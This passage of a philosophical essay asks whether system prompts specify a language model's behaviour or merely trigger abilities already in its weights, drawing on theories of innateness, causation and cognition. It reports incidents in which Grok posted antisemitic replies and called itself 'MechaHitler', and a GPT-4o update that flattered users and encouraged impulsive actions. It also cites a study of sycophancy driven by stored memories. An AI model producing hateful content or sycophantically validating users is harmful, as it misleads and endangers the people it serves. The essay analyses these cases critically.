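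Two models can refuse at similar rates for different reasons, one mainly because of its prompt and the other because of its weights. Even the prompted model relied on its weights to recognise a toxic request, because the shortest prompt only asked it to refuse anything unsafe and didn't list what that covers.

### Grok, July 2025

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the change had brought discarded instructions back into use. The company said it had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking what changed, and had traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend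 people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging.

Those lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. xAI says they led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over its "core values". If so, much of the content came from users' posts in the context. But Engadget reports that Grok also produced Nazi references without any such prompting, and those must have come from its training. Some researchers attribute this sort of spillover to the character that a few lines can evoke.

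Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause of the behaviour than a prompt. He spoke before xAI published its explanation, and he was discussing a different line, which the company had already deleted. Musk later gave his view some support in a post quoted by Maginative (2025). He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and he blamed the "foundation model", the underlying trained network.

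Removing lines from a prompt and observing the result is the right way to test whether they matter, and if xAI reported its test accurately, three short instructions made a very large difference. xAI's statement gives no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without them. Tests on a single model also cannot show how those lines would have affected another, perhaps one trained more thoroughly against hate speech. The episode therefore supports the claim that the prompt was a cause, but gives much less support to the claim that it specified what happened, since nobody could have predicted the replies from the instructions.

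Grok 4, released soon afterwards, had a fault that came from the model itself. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and tried to match it. Willison reports that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt that required answers to come from "independent analysis".

### GPT-4o, April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to changes in training, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says it changed the system prompt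 late on Sunday 27 April to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

The system prompt may have contributed to this fault, although the case looks like a fault in the weights with a temporary patch in the prompt. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy of that message included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation, which is similar to one of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour.

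OpenAI would have needed to measure sycophancy in the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts, to separate the two causes. Its public accounts include none of those four measurements. They do show that OpenAI considered the prompt change insufficient, since it replaced the model the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

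The update also went against a written standard. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had extensive tests of whether its models rank instructions correctly, but it didn't test for sycophancy before release. A model could pass every one of those instruction tests and still flatter people, because flattery needn't break any instruction in the conversation.

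OpenAI also noticed that stored memories of a user sometimes made the problem worse. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by putting facts about an invented user in the system prompt and asking questions to which those facts were irrelevant. When they tested whether the user's stored beliefs made models agree too readily, the median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. That figure overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and counted repeated attempts at each. The result still shows that text in a system prompt can change a model's answers without instructing it to do anything.

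### Obedience as a trained disposition

After the Grok episode, Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). But models also predict the next word when they follow instructions, as GPT 5.4 did when it kept 98.4% of plainly stated rules.

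A better argument for the trigger view is that a model obeys the shop's rules only because of its post-training. Whenever the assistant follows a rule, on this argument, it exercises a disposition that was in the weights before the shop wrote the rule. If so, even perfect compliance couldn't refute the trigger view.

The premise is true. But if the trigger view is consistent with perfect compliance, it is also consistent with poor compliance, which would only mean that the disposition is weak. No compliance rate supports the trigger view, because the view is consistent with all of them.

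The argument also leaves out how general the disposition to follow instructions is. The disposition explains why the model does what the prompt asks, but it covers many possible instructions, so the prompt explains why the model does one thing and not another. The disposition is like the wiring of a lift that can go to any floor. To explain why the lift stopped at the fourth floor and not the sixth, you need to know which button somebody pressed. A doorbell button, by contrast, only sets off the one response the bell is wired to give.

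A defender of the specification view can therefore accept that obedience is in the weights, just as a Java program depends on a virtual machine that didn't already contain it. The football experiment fits this reply well, because the reasoning models named the right winner whether hits or misses counted toward the score. Their weights were the same in both cases, so the difference in their answers must come from the text.

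How well the reply holds depends on how reliably the model interprets its instructions. The same plainly worded rules nearly determine what GPT 5.4 does, while Qwen 3 235B broke them in two thirds of the tests. Reliability also helps only with what an instruction asks for. One of Grok's instructions was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and in a thread full of extremist posts, a more obedient model might have behaved even worse.

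## What it means for a prompt to trigger a capacity

The trigger view needs a narrower sense of "trigger" than the everyday one, which is just to set something off. Nobody would dispute that a prompt sets off a capacity in the everyday sense, since double-clicking an icon sets off a spreadsheet program too. In the narrower sense, a trigger starts something without supplying it. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to define that sense, mostly while debating which ideas and abilities people are born with. Whether the shop's prompt counts as a trigger depends on which of their definitions we use.

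### Triggering and learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished triggering from learning in his 1981 essay "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy". He argued that people don't learn most of their concepts. A concept can be innate in his sense and still be unavailable to a newborn, because a particular experience may have to trigger it. As Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, Fodor regarded triggering as a "brute-causal" process and learning as a "rational-causal" one.

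Fodor modelled learning as hypothesis testing. A child who hears adults call some animals dogs and others cats gets evidence for or against each guess about what a dog is. In a passage quoted by Japola-DesVergnes (2013), Fodor gives these guesses the form "the concept being learned is the concept of something which is…", and the learner has to fill in the blank. A trigger can cause someone to have a concept without giving them evidence for any such guess, as a bump on the head would if it gave someone the concept of a dog.

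The shop's line "Pass billing disputes to a person" isn't a trigger on Fodor's definition, because the model's behaviour changes with the line's meaning. If someone replaced "billing disputes" with "delivery complaints", a model that follows instructions well would pass on delivery complaints instead. A made-up word such as "florrup" would be a trigger if somebody had trained the model to request a hand-over whenever a message contained it. Nothing about the word makes a hand-over appropriate, and the trainer could have picked any other.

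But the model doesn't learn from the billing line in Fodor's sense either. Its weights stay the same, so it acquires nothing that outlasts the conversation, and the line isn't evidence for a hypothesis, except perhaps one about what the shop wants. Fodor was explaining how people come to have concepts, and his two categories don't cover everything an input can do.

In *Fodor's nativism*, Kim Sterelny leaves room for a process between the two Fodor describes. He agrees that people mostly don't acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but he denies that the experiences behind them are arbitrary. He says the mind processes those experiences, so acquiring a concept is more than "switching on a little cognitive machine already there". The billing line fits this description better than either of Fodor's, because its meaning affects what the model does even though the model isn't testing a hypothesis.

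### Inputs that are poorer than the result

Muhammad Ali Khalidi applies the word "trigger" more widely than Fodor does. In *Nature and Nurture in Cognition* (Khalidi, 2002), he develops the philosopher Stephen Stich's contrast between triggering and teaching. A teacher supplies the content of a belief, while a trigger helps to bring the belief about without supplying all of its content. *Innate Cognitive Capacities* (Khalidi, 2007) defines an ability as innate in an organism if it would appear under conditions that supply little information compared with the ability itself, and these conditions are the trigger.

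His main example is birdsong. Flycatchers reared in isolation sing the same song as those reared in the wild, so the song can't have come from other birds. The definition makes triggering a matter of degree, because an input can contain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of what results.

Obeying "Never discuss competitors" requires knowing which companies sell the same goods and noticing when a customer alludes to one. The instruction contains none of that knowledge, so on Khalidi's definition it largely triggers the behaviour. The limit of three sentences is different because the prompt gives the number, but following it still requires knowing what a sentence is and how to fit an answer into three of them.

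So Khalidi and Fodor would disagree about the rule on competitors. Fodor would look at the kind of connection between the rule and the behaviour, and Khalidi at how much of the behaviour the rule contains. Khalidi rejects the idea that triggering is brute-causal, because triggers would then be like "bolts of lightning or bumps on the head". Linguists who think children have an innate capacity for language still study which sentences a child has to hear, and how many.

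Khalidi's definition seems to make any general conclusion innate, because such a conclusion goes beyond the evidence for it. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans and concludes that all swans are white believes more than she has observed, but nobody thinks the belief is innate. Khalidi tries to avoid this problem by arguing that both sides in the debate accept some innate principles of learning, so they leave out whatever those principles contribute and argue about the rest. The two sides in the dispute about prompts could likewise leave out the model's knowledge of English. The shop's prompt would then look less impoverished, since the meaning of "competitor" would no longer count as missing from it. There would still be a gap, because no dictionary lists the shop's rivals or explains how to refuse politely.

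A successful detailed prompt doesn't show that the model lacked the ability beforehand. Khalidi compares this to smashing a glass with a sledgehammer. You can't tell whether the glass was fragile or tough until you hit an identical one more gently. If the shop writes two pages on how to recognise billing disputes and the assistant then recognises them well, the two pages may have taught the model something or may have been unnecessary.

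Plato's dialogue *Meno*, the oldest example in this literature, has the same problem. Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy to a geometrical proof by asking questions, and Plato takes this to show that the boy already had the knowledge. Khalidi notes that the questions are notorious for their hints and introduce several new concepts, so the boy may have learned the proof from Socrates. Similarly, when a model gives a good answer after a series of leading prompts, the answer may have come from the prompts rather than from a capacity already in the weights.

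How often a behaviour appears is also a poor guide to whether it comes from the weights. Nearly everyone believes that water quenches thirst, but people learn this by drinking water. Exceptional talent at chess may be partly innate, even though it appears only in people who come across the game. Similarly, if every shop put its delivery times in its prompt, every shop's assistant would know them from the prompt rather than from its weights. But a skill that appears only after one unusual request might still come entirely from training.

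### Why now, and why this response

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske used "trigger" for a different contrast, between triggering and structuring causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This triggering cause explains why the door opened at that moment, but not why the thermostat controls the garage door instead of the heating. The structuring cause explains that wiring. The owner may have chosen it to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke.

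The double-charged customer's message is a triggering cause in this sense. It explains why the assistant requests a hand-over now, but not why such a message leads to a hand-over rather than an apology. To explain that, we have to mention the weights, the hand-over tool in the scaffold and the billing line in the system prompt. So on Dretske's distinction, the system prompt seems to be a structuring cause. The computing example in the abstract of *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) also suggests this. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. A defender of the specification view would group the system prompt with the programming.

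However, the distinction depends on what one holds fixed. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of something else. The electrician's work, for example, triggered the state in which the thermostat was connected. When someone at the shop saves a new prompt on Monday evening, this triggers a change in the assistant's set-up, and the new set-up then structures every conversation on Tuesday.

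The comparison with wiring is also physically inexact, because a thermostat's wires stay in the wall, whereas the model receives the system prompt again with every message, in the same sequence of tokens. Someone who treats the weights as the wiring can therefore treat everything in the context, including the system prompt, as a trigger, like a change in the weather. Counting the prompt as structure seems more natural when comparing customers, because they all get the same prompt, but Dretske's distinction doesn't require this.

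Here is how the three definitions apply to the shop:

| Input | Fodor | Khalidi | Dretske |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billing line in the system prompt | Not a trigger, because the hand-over fits its meaning | Mostly a trigger, because it doesn't explain how to recognise a dispute | A structuring cause, if the prompt is the same for every customer |
| The customer's complaint about a double charge | Not a trigger, for the same reason | Mostly a trigger | A triggering cause |
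| The made-up word "florrup" in a customer's message | A trigger | A trigger | A triggering cause |

Only the made-up word counts as a trigger under every definition. Khalidi's definition strongly supports the claim that ordinary prompts are triggers, but Fodor's doesn't support it at all.

### A doorbell, a jukebox and a player piano

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing which input selects a behaviour with where the content of that behaviour comes from. Three machines that make music show how the two can differ.

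"Florrup" works like a doorbell with one button and one chime. The visitor decides whether and when the chime sounds, but has no influence over the notes.

In their 1992 essay "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides imagined that extraterrestrials had replaced every person on Earth with a jukebox. The jukeboxes are identical, and each holds thousands of songs and selects one based on its location and the date. Those in Rio would all play one song, while those in Beijing would all play another. Every machine contained all the songs from the start, although an observer might think the jukeboxes had picked up the local music from their neighbours. An ordinary jukebox in a bar also has its songs stored in advance, but customers select them with buttons. They control exactly which song plays but add nothing to the music itself.

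Linguists also use "trigger" for choices like this. *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* (Dupre, 2021) discusses triggering models of language acquisition, which attribute the structure of a grammar to innate guidance. In a well-known version, the sentences a child hears set innate switches, one of which might decide whether verbs come before or after their objects. Twenty two-way switches would allow about a million grammars, so a trigger can select from a very large range.

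Each hole punched in a player piano's paper roll makes the piano play a particular note at a particular moment. The roll determines the tune, but the piano's hammers and strings produce the sound, so no roll can make it sound like a trumpet.

A small change to the input can distinguish a player piano from a jukebox. Moving one hole in the piano roll changes one note, while changing one digit of the jukebox code selects a different song. The shop could try this by adding "Customers may return goods within 43 days" to its prompt. If the assistant tells customers 43 days, and says 44 when the shop changes the number, that part of its reply comes from the prompt. The rest of the sentence about returns, including its grammar and friendly tone, comes from the weights. The instruction "Always respond in riddles" also relies on the weights, because it selects a style without containing a single riddle.

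Whole prompts, and even whole replies, are hard to sort into triggered and specified, because a single sentence can contain some of each. If a shop's system prompt sets a 43-day refund period and the model promises a refund within 43 days, the number comes from the prompt and the wording comes from training, so the trigger view may be right about the wording but wrong about the number.

### Measuring how finely a prompt controls behaviour

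The jukebox's buttons have what philosophers of science call high causal specificity, which the doorbell's button lacks. A cause has this property if changing it in many different ways changes the effect in many different ways. James Woodward discussed the property in "Causation in Biology" (2010), and Paul Griffiths and several co-authors proposed a way to measure it in "Measuring Causal Specificity" (2015).

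Their measure comes from information theory. Let $E$ be the effect, such as the language of a reply, and let $p(e)$ be the probability of each possible value $e$. The uncertainty about $E$, in bits, is its entropy:

$$H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$$

Let $\hat C$ be the cause, with the hat as a reminder that an experimenter sets its value. The specificity of the cause is the amount by which knowing its value reduces the uncertainty about the effect:

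$$I(\hat C; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat C)$$

Here $H(E \mid \hat C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the value of the cause is known. The experimenter has to set the cause because ordinary records can be misleading. If the shop uses its Spanish prompt only for customers who write in Spanish, the replies may be in Spanish because of the customers' messages.

Suppose the experimenter adds a line to the prompt telling the model to reply in English, Spanish, French or German, chosen at random with equal probability, and the model always obeys. The four reply languages are equally likely, so $H(E) = 2$ bits. The prompt determines the language, so $H(E \mid \hat C) = 0$ and the specificity is 2 bits.

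If the model obeys nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three languages at random, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.63 bits, and the specificity falls from 2 bits to 1.37. A 10% failure rate therefore removes almost a third of the prompt's control over the language. Adding paraphrases doesn't increase the specificity. With two equivalent wordings for each language, the experimenter chooses among eight prompts, but the specificity is still 2 bits if the model always obeys.

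An on-off code word can have at most 1 bit of specificity, because it has only two settings. It reaches 1 bit only if the experimenter includes the word in half the trials and the two settings always lead to different behaviour. If the word appears in one trial out of a hundred, its specificity is at most 0.08 bits. Griffiths and his co-authors stress that a cause has specificity only relative to a set of settings and their probabilities.

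*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) analyses the layers of small neural networks using the special case in which all settings are equally likely. A larger weight doesn't always mean more control. For one common type of connection, control peaked at a weight of about 2.7, because a very large weight pushes nearly every output to the same extreme. The calculation takes a lot of computing even for small networks, so the experiment used images of only five of the ten handwritten digits, shrunk to five pixels by five. Nobody could try every possible system prompt on a large language model, so any figure for its prompts would describe only the ones the experimenter chose.

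Choosing the settings in advance protects against the common mistake of identifying a trigger only after seeing the response. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 paper under review, cites Noam Chomsky's criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explained what people say by stimuli in their surroundings, but Chomsky objected that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark. Someone who reads through a prompt after a bad reply and picks out a line that seems to fit makes the same mistake. Removing lines and watching for changes, as xAI says it did with Grok, avoids it.

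The paper also argues that a language model's output, unlike human speech, is always tied to identifiable stimuli around it. Even if that is true, it doesn't support the trigger view, because output can depend on an input whether the input specifies it or triggers it. A player piano depends on its roll, which specifies the notes, just as completely as a jukebox depends on its buttons, which select songs already stored inside.

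Specificity has the same limitation, because it measures how much an input selects regardless of where the selected thing comes from. The next table assumes that every setting is equally likely and that the machines never fail.

| Machine and choice | Specificity | Where the tune is |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell, pressed or not | 1 bit | In the bell |
| Player piano with one roll, loaded or not | 1 bit | On the roll |
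| Jukebox with 1,024 songs | 10 bits | In the jukebox |
| Player piano with a cabinet of 1,024 rolls | 10 bits | On the rolls |

A specificity score doesn't show whether the content came from the prompt or the weights. The jukebox scores as high as the piano with the full cabinet, although every song is already in the jukebox. A low score is no more informative. Suppose the shop's assistant quotes the 300-word returns policy whenever the prompt includes it. If the shop chooses only whether to include the policy, that choice has a specificity of at most 1 bit, even though the shop wrote all 300 words. A code word that made a model recite 300 words from its training data could have the same score.

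Khalidi gives a related reason for not measuring triggers in bits. He thinks no statistical measure of information captures the content of even a simple cognitive ability, because such a measure counts every feature of the environment that varies with the ability, and most of those features have nothing to do with its content.

Very high specificity does rule out one version of the trigger view, in which the weights store a separate reply for every prompt. An AI shop assistant can read a 20-digit order number in its context and repeat it to the customer. There are $10^{20}$ such numbers, so specifying one takes about 66 bits. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold only $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, far too few to store a separate reply for each order number. The weights must contain a more general ability, in this case the ability to copy.

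Defenders of the trigger view can accept this, since few of them think that a model contains finished replies. They can say that the weights hold elements and ways of combining them. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* calls this power "productivity" and says that language models have a great deal of it. But a piano can also play any number of tunes with a fixed set of strings, and we don't conclude that the tunes were in the piano. If "already in the weights" covered everything the weights could produce from some input, it would cover the order number too.

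### Genes as instructions

Biologists and philosophers have had a very similar argument about genes. On a popular picture, the genome contains the instructions for building an organism, and the environment provides materials and an occasional trigger. Khalidi rejects this picture for cognitive abilities, although he defends the view that some are innate. He cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who accepts that a gene codes for a particular protein but denies that genes code for complex traits such as camouflage, because too many steps lie between the protein and the trait.

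The same caution applies to talk of courtesy or honesty "in the weights". The weights directly determine a score for each possible next token. Khalidi instead treats an innate ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass will crack if somebody taps it, even though the pattern of cracks isn't stored in the glass.

Griffiths and Russell Gray made a more general objection in their 1994 paper "Developmental Systems and Evolutionary Explanation". They argued that genes are one resource for development among many, along with the contents of the egg cell, the nest and, in people, the language that children hear. These resources do different things, but they don't divide into two fundamental kinds, genes and everything else. Philosophers call this claim the parity thesis, and the wider approach developmental systems theory.

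In alligators, for example, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the hatchlings. If you vary the temperature and hold the genes fixed, the hatchlings' sex carries information about the temperature. If you vary the genes instead, their other traits carry information about the genes. A biologist who calls the genes the message and the temperature a background condition has chosen to vary the genes and hold the temperature fixed.

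Both sides can use the comparison with genes. On the trigger view, the weights resemble the genome and the prompt resembles the temperature of the nest. On the specification view, the prompt resembles the sequence of instructions, and the weights resemble the cell machinery that reads any sequence it receives. The parity thesis counts against both views, since each assumes that one factor contains the instructions and the other only helps.

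Woodward replied to claims of parity by arguing that causes can differ in specificity even when all of them are necessary. A cell uses an enzyme called RNA polymerase to copy its DNA into RNA. The enzyme is a cause because there is no copy without it. But its presence or absence mostly determines whether a copy is made, whereas many different changes to the DNA produce corresponding changes in the copy.

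This reply doesn't make DNA unique. Cells often cut pieces out of an RNA copy and join the rest, and other molecules influence which pieces remain. One fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, can produce 38,016 different messages this way, or about 15 bits if all were equally likely. Griffiths, who had co-written the parity thesis, proposed his measure of specificity with co-authors in 2015, and they used it to compare coding DNA with other factors in a simple model of how cells make RNA. The debate over whether genes are special had become a question of how much each factor controls, and over what range.

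Whether the prompt or the weights give someone more control over a language model's behaviour depends on the range of options they have for each. A shop that can choose among three models has at most 1.6 bits of control through the weights. If it writes 16 prompts that produce 16 different behaviours, it has 4 bits through the prompt. A company that trains models might test a thousand versions of the weights with one standard prompt, and could have up to 10 bits through the weights.

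The same can happen with a single reply. Khalidi makes the point with a maize plant, adapting an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose, similarly, that the shop's assistant gives a customer a three-sentence answer. If the shop removes the length limit from the prompt, the same model still writes three sentences, while a rival model with the original prompt writes five. In that comparison, the length is due to the model. But if the shop asks for full explanations, its own model writes nine sentences, and a third model with the original prompt writes three. In this second comparison, the length of the same original answer seems to be due to the prompt.

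Khalidi thinks we can avoid this problem with cognitive abilities, because we can directly compare the content of the input with the content of the result. He describes a species of bird that develops its normal song when it grows up alone but not when it is deaf. The bird needs to hear itself, but it doesn't need another bird to copy, so what it hears triggers the song without supplying it. Suppose the shop's assistant handles disputes well when the prompt contains the one-line billing rule, and badly when it doesn't. The rule would then be necessary, but it wouldn't contain the assistant's skill.

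## Cognitive science accounts of words as cues and of minds as dynamical systems

The shop's one-line billing rule works because the model has already learned a good deal about bills and complaints. Some cognitive scientists think all words work this way, in people as well as in machines. On their account, a word changes the hearer's state rather than carrying a meaning to unpack, and what the hearer understands depends on both the word and the great deal the hearer already knows.

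### Words as cues

In 1979 the psychologist David Rumelhart compared a listener understanding speech to a palaeontologist reconstructing a whole dinosaur from a few bones and a knowledge of dinosaurs, with words as the bones. Jeffrey Elman developed the idea in his 2004 article "An Alternative View of the Mental Lexicon", which treats words as stimuli that act directly on mental states, much as sights and sounds do. In a 2019 review, Gary Lupyan and Molly Lewis called the position "words as cues" and contrasted it with the assumption that words map onto concepts people already have.

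Lupyan and Sharon Thompson-Schill found in 2012 that people recognise a picture of a dog faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. On the cue account, this is because the word puts the hearer in a state that suits dogs in general, whereas a bark suggests one particular dog. But the result is also compatible with stored meanings, since the word may retrieve the concept more directly than the bark does.

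Rumelhart compares words to bones from which an animal is reconstructed. A bone is evidence about the animal, and a different bone would justify a different reconstruction, so the comparison doesn't make words triggers in Fodor's narrow sense.

### Elman's networks

Most theories of language assume that people store words in a mental dictionary, or lexicon, where each entry lists a word's sound, grammar and meaning. In *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, Elman (2009) argues that people can know all this without such a dictionary.

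His argument begins with the simple recurrent network, a small neural network that reads one word at a time. Between its input and output is a layer of hidden units, which receive the current word $x_t$ together with a copy of their own previous values, $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Training fixes the weights $W$ and $U$, and $f$ keeps each value between 0 and 1. The network is trained only to predict the next word from $h_t$, on sentences that don't label which words are nouns. After training, words with similar grammar and meaning produce neighbouring hidden states.

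Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman studied how such a network handles structure by training one with only two hidden units on a toy language. Each sentence was a run of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, so the network had to keep count. Its state is a point in a square, with one coordinate per hidden unit. Each *a* moves the point closer to a fixed location, called an attractor. The first *b* moves the point to another region and changes the dynamics, so that each further *b* pushes the point away from a location called a repellor.

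The network counts correctly because it moves away from the repellor at the inverse of the rate at which it approached the attractor. In a simplified case, each *a* halves the distance, so an eighth of it remains after three *a*s. If each *b* doubles the distance, three *b*s bring the network back to where it started, and it then predicts a new sentence.

After the same *b*, this network predicts either another *b* or a new sentence, depending on its state when the *b* arrives, so it would be hard to write a dictionary entry for *b*. Elman concludes that words are external stimuli that alter a system's state, and that what looks like a rule of grammar comes from the system's dynamics.

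Elman supports this with experiments on readers. In one line of work, Bicknell, Elman and colleagues found that people read "The mechanic checked the brakes" more easily than "The journalist checked the brakes". A dictionary entry for "check" that explained this would have to list what people in each profession check. Elman thinks a lexicon would have to either include a vast amount of knowledge about events or leave out nearly everything people know about words, and he rejects both options.

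The network shows that a system can process structured sequences without a dictionary, but not that people do it the same way. The reading experiments tested people, but their results are consistent with the possibility that readers consult a mental dictionary first and quickly add general knowledge.

### Sentences as structures to decode

On the opposing view, the meanings of a sentence's words and the way grammar combines them determine its content, and the hearer works that content out. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the two classic reasons for this principle, called compositionality. People can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".

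The shop relies on the second ability. "Refund the customer before you contact the courier" and "Contact the courier before you refund the customer" use the same words but require the two actions in opposite orders. The cue account can accommodate this difference because Elman's networks are sensitive to word order. The objection is that the account still allows a network to learn to obey one sentence and not the other. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to explain such abilities or explain them only by implementing a system of symbols and rules.

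The evidence from newer networks is mixed. In the tests that Millière and Buckner review, transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but almost completely failed to produce structures missing from their training, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work traced part of that failure to artefacts in the tests. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni then trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics found it still failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than it had seen in training.

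People aren't perfectly systematic either. According to Elman, simple recurrent networks perform gradually worse as sentences become more complex, and both they and people struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog saw chased ran away". A compositional theory needs an extra assumption, usually limited memory, to explain why people find this grammatical sentence so hard.

The cue account is weakest where the shop's prompt gives the model new information. A palaeontologist can infer a missing rib from knowing that dinosaurs have ribs, but a model can't infer a 43-day refund period from what it knows about shops.

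### States, attractors and control parameters

Elman's attractors come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes anything whose state changes over time according to a rule:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x;\lambda)$$

The state, $x$, is the current value of whatever changes, and its trajectory is the path it follows. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby trajectories approach. The control parameter, $\lambda$, is a quantity that is set from outside and alters the rule by which the state changes.

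The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995) that minds are dynamical systems. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve a little, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. The governor does this without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction, although an engineer could build a device that worked that way. Van Gelder suggested that much of cognition might work as the governor does.

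The best-known psychological example is an experiment on finger movements that Scott Kelso published in 1984. People wagged their two index fingers in alternation, in time with a metronome, while the experimenter raised the tempo. At a certain speed their fingers switched involuntarily to moving in and out together. Kelso, Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz later modelled the switch with one variable, the lag $\phi$ between the fingers:

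$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

Moving together ($\phi = 0$) is an attractor whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive. Alternating ($\phi = \pi$) is an attractor only while $b/a$ is greater than one quarter, and raising the tempo lowers that ratio. When the metronome slows down again, people usually keep moving their fingers together, because that pattern has remained stable.

The tempo causes the switch but contains no description of either pattern. A defender of the trigger view might hope that prompts work the same way.

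### Is a prompt like a tempo?

A system prompt is like a tempo in that it usually stays fixed while the conversation changes, and a small change to it can alter much of what the model writes. The three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts didn't describe those posts, just as a metronome doesn't describe the finger movements made in time with it.

But tempo is a single number, and Kelso's volunteers had only two stable patterns to switch between, so the tempo's causal specificity is at most 1 bit. A prompt has parts, and changing one part can change the corresponding part of the reply, as when the shop replaces 43 days with 44. The shop can also ask for a combination of behaviours that nobody has requested before.

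Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, use a looser idea, treating words as constraints that make some continuations of an interaction easier and others harder. Applied to language models, this means that the user's prompt and the earlier training on human feedback both constrain the output. This idea fits prompts better than the comparison with tempo, because constraints can be numerous and detailed. But it does less to settle whether prompts specify behaviour or trigger existing capacities, since a constraint can do anything from slightly changing the tone to setting an exact number.

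When a model generates text, we can treat the whole context as the state, which each new token extends, and the weights $\theta$ as fixed parameters. The system prompt $s$ is then part of the starting state. Or we can treat $s$ as a parameter, because the software resends it unchanged, and the rest of the conversation as the state. Both descriptions give exactly the same probabilities, so the mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. Elman's *b* also had both roles, since it moved the network's state and changed the dynamics.

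We can test whether the starting point continues to matter. Trajectories that begin at different points near an attractor end up in the same place. If conversations under many different system prompts ended alike, the wording of any one prompt would explain little about the ending.

### Frames, salience and construal

Experiments on prompts have also borrowed ideas from linguists who study how wording shapes understanding. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested three of these ideas on small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: frame, the background against which someone interprets a sentence; salience, how prominent each piece of information is; and construal, the kind of problem a task appears to be. They kept each task fixed and changed only an instruction of a sentence or two.

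To test frames, they gave the models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. One instruction was neutral, and the others told the model to focus on support, on conflict or on missing information. The label varied with the instruction for 24% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the model. The instruction to focus on missing information raised the share of "left open" answers by 16 to 27 percentage points. Mistral 7B recognised 18.7% of the contradictions with the neutral instruction and 45.2% when told to focus on conflict.

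The instructions didn't always shift answers in the intended direction or improve accuracy. The instruction to look for support made Mistral slightly less likely to answer that the first sentence implied the second. The instruction about missing information lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 4B, the most accurate of the three models, from 85.8% to 75.4%.

Salience had less consistent effects. When Kim and colleagues told Mistral to look for evidence against a claim, it identified 29.9% of false claims, up from 10.8%, but it recognised far fewer true ones and its overall accuracy fell. Construal had hardly any effect. Telling a model that a question required a comparison, or a link between two facts, did not improve results overall compared with just asking for the answer, even when the description was correct.

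The frame instructions didn't identify which pairs were contradictions, so the models still had to classify the pairs. In this respect the instructions acted as cues. But the changes usually matched what the instructions described, unlike the effects of a tempo, which describes nothing. In seven of the nine combinations of model and instruction, the described answer became more common by at least eight percentage points. The study used one hand-written wording for each condition, so a paraphrase might have had a different effect.

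### Trajectories through a conversation

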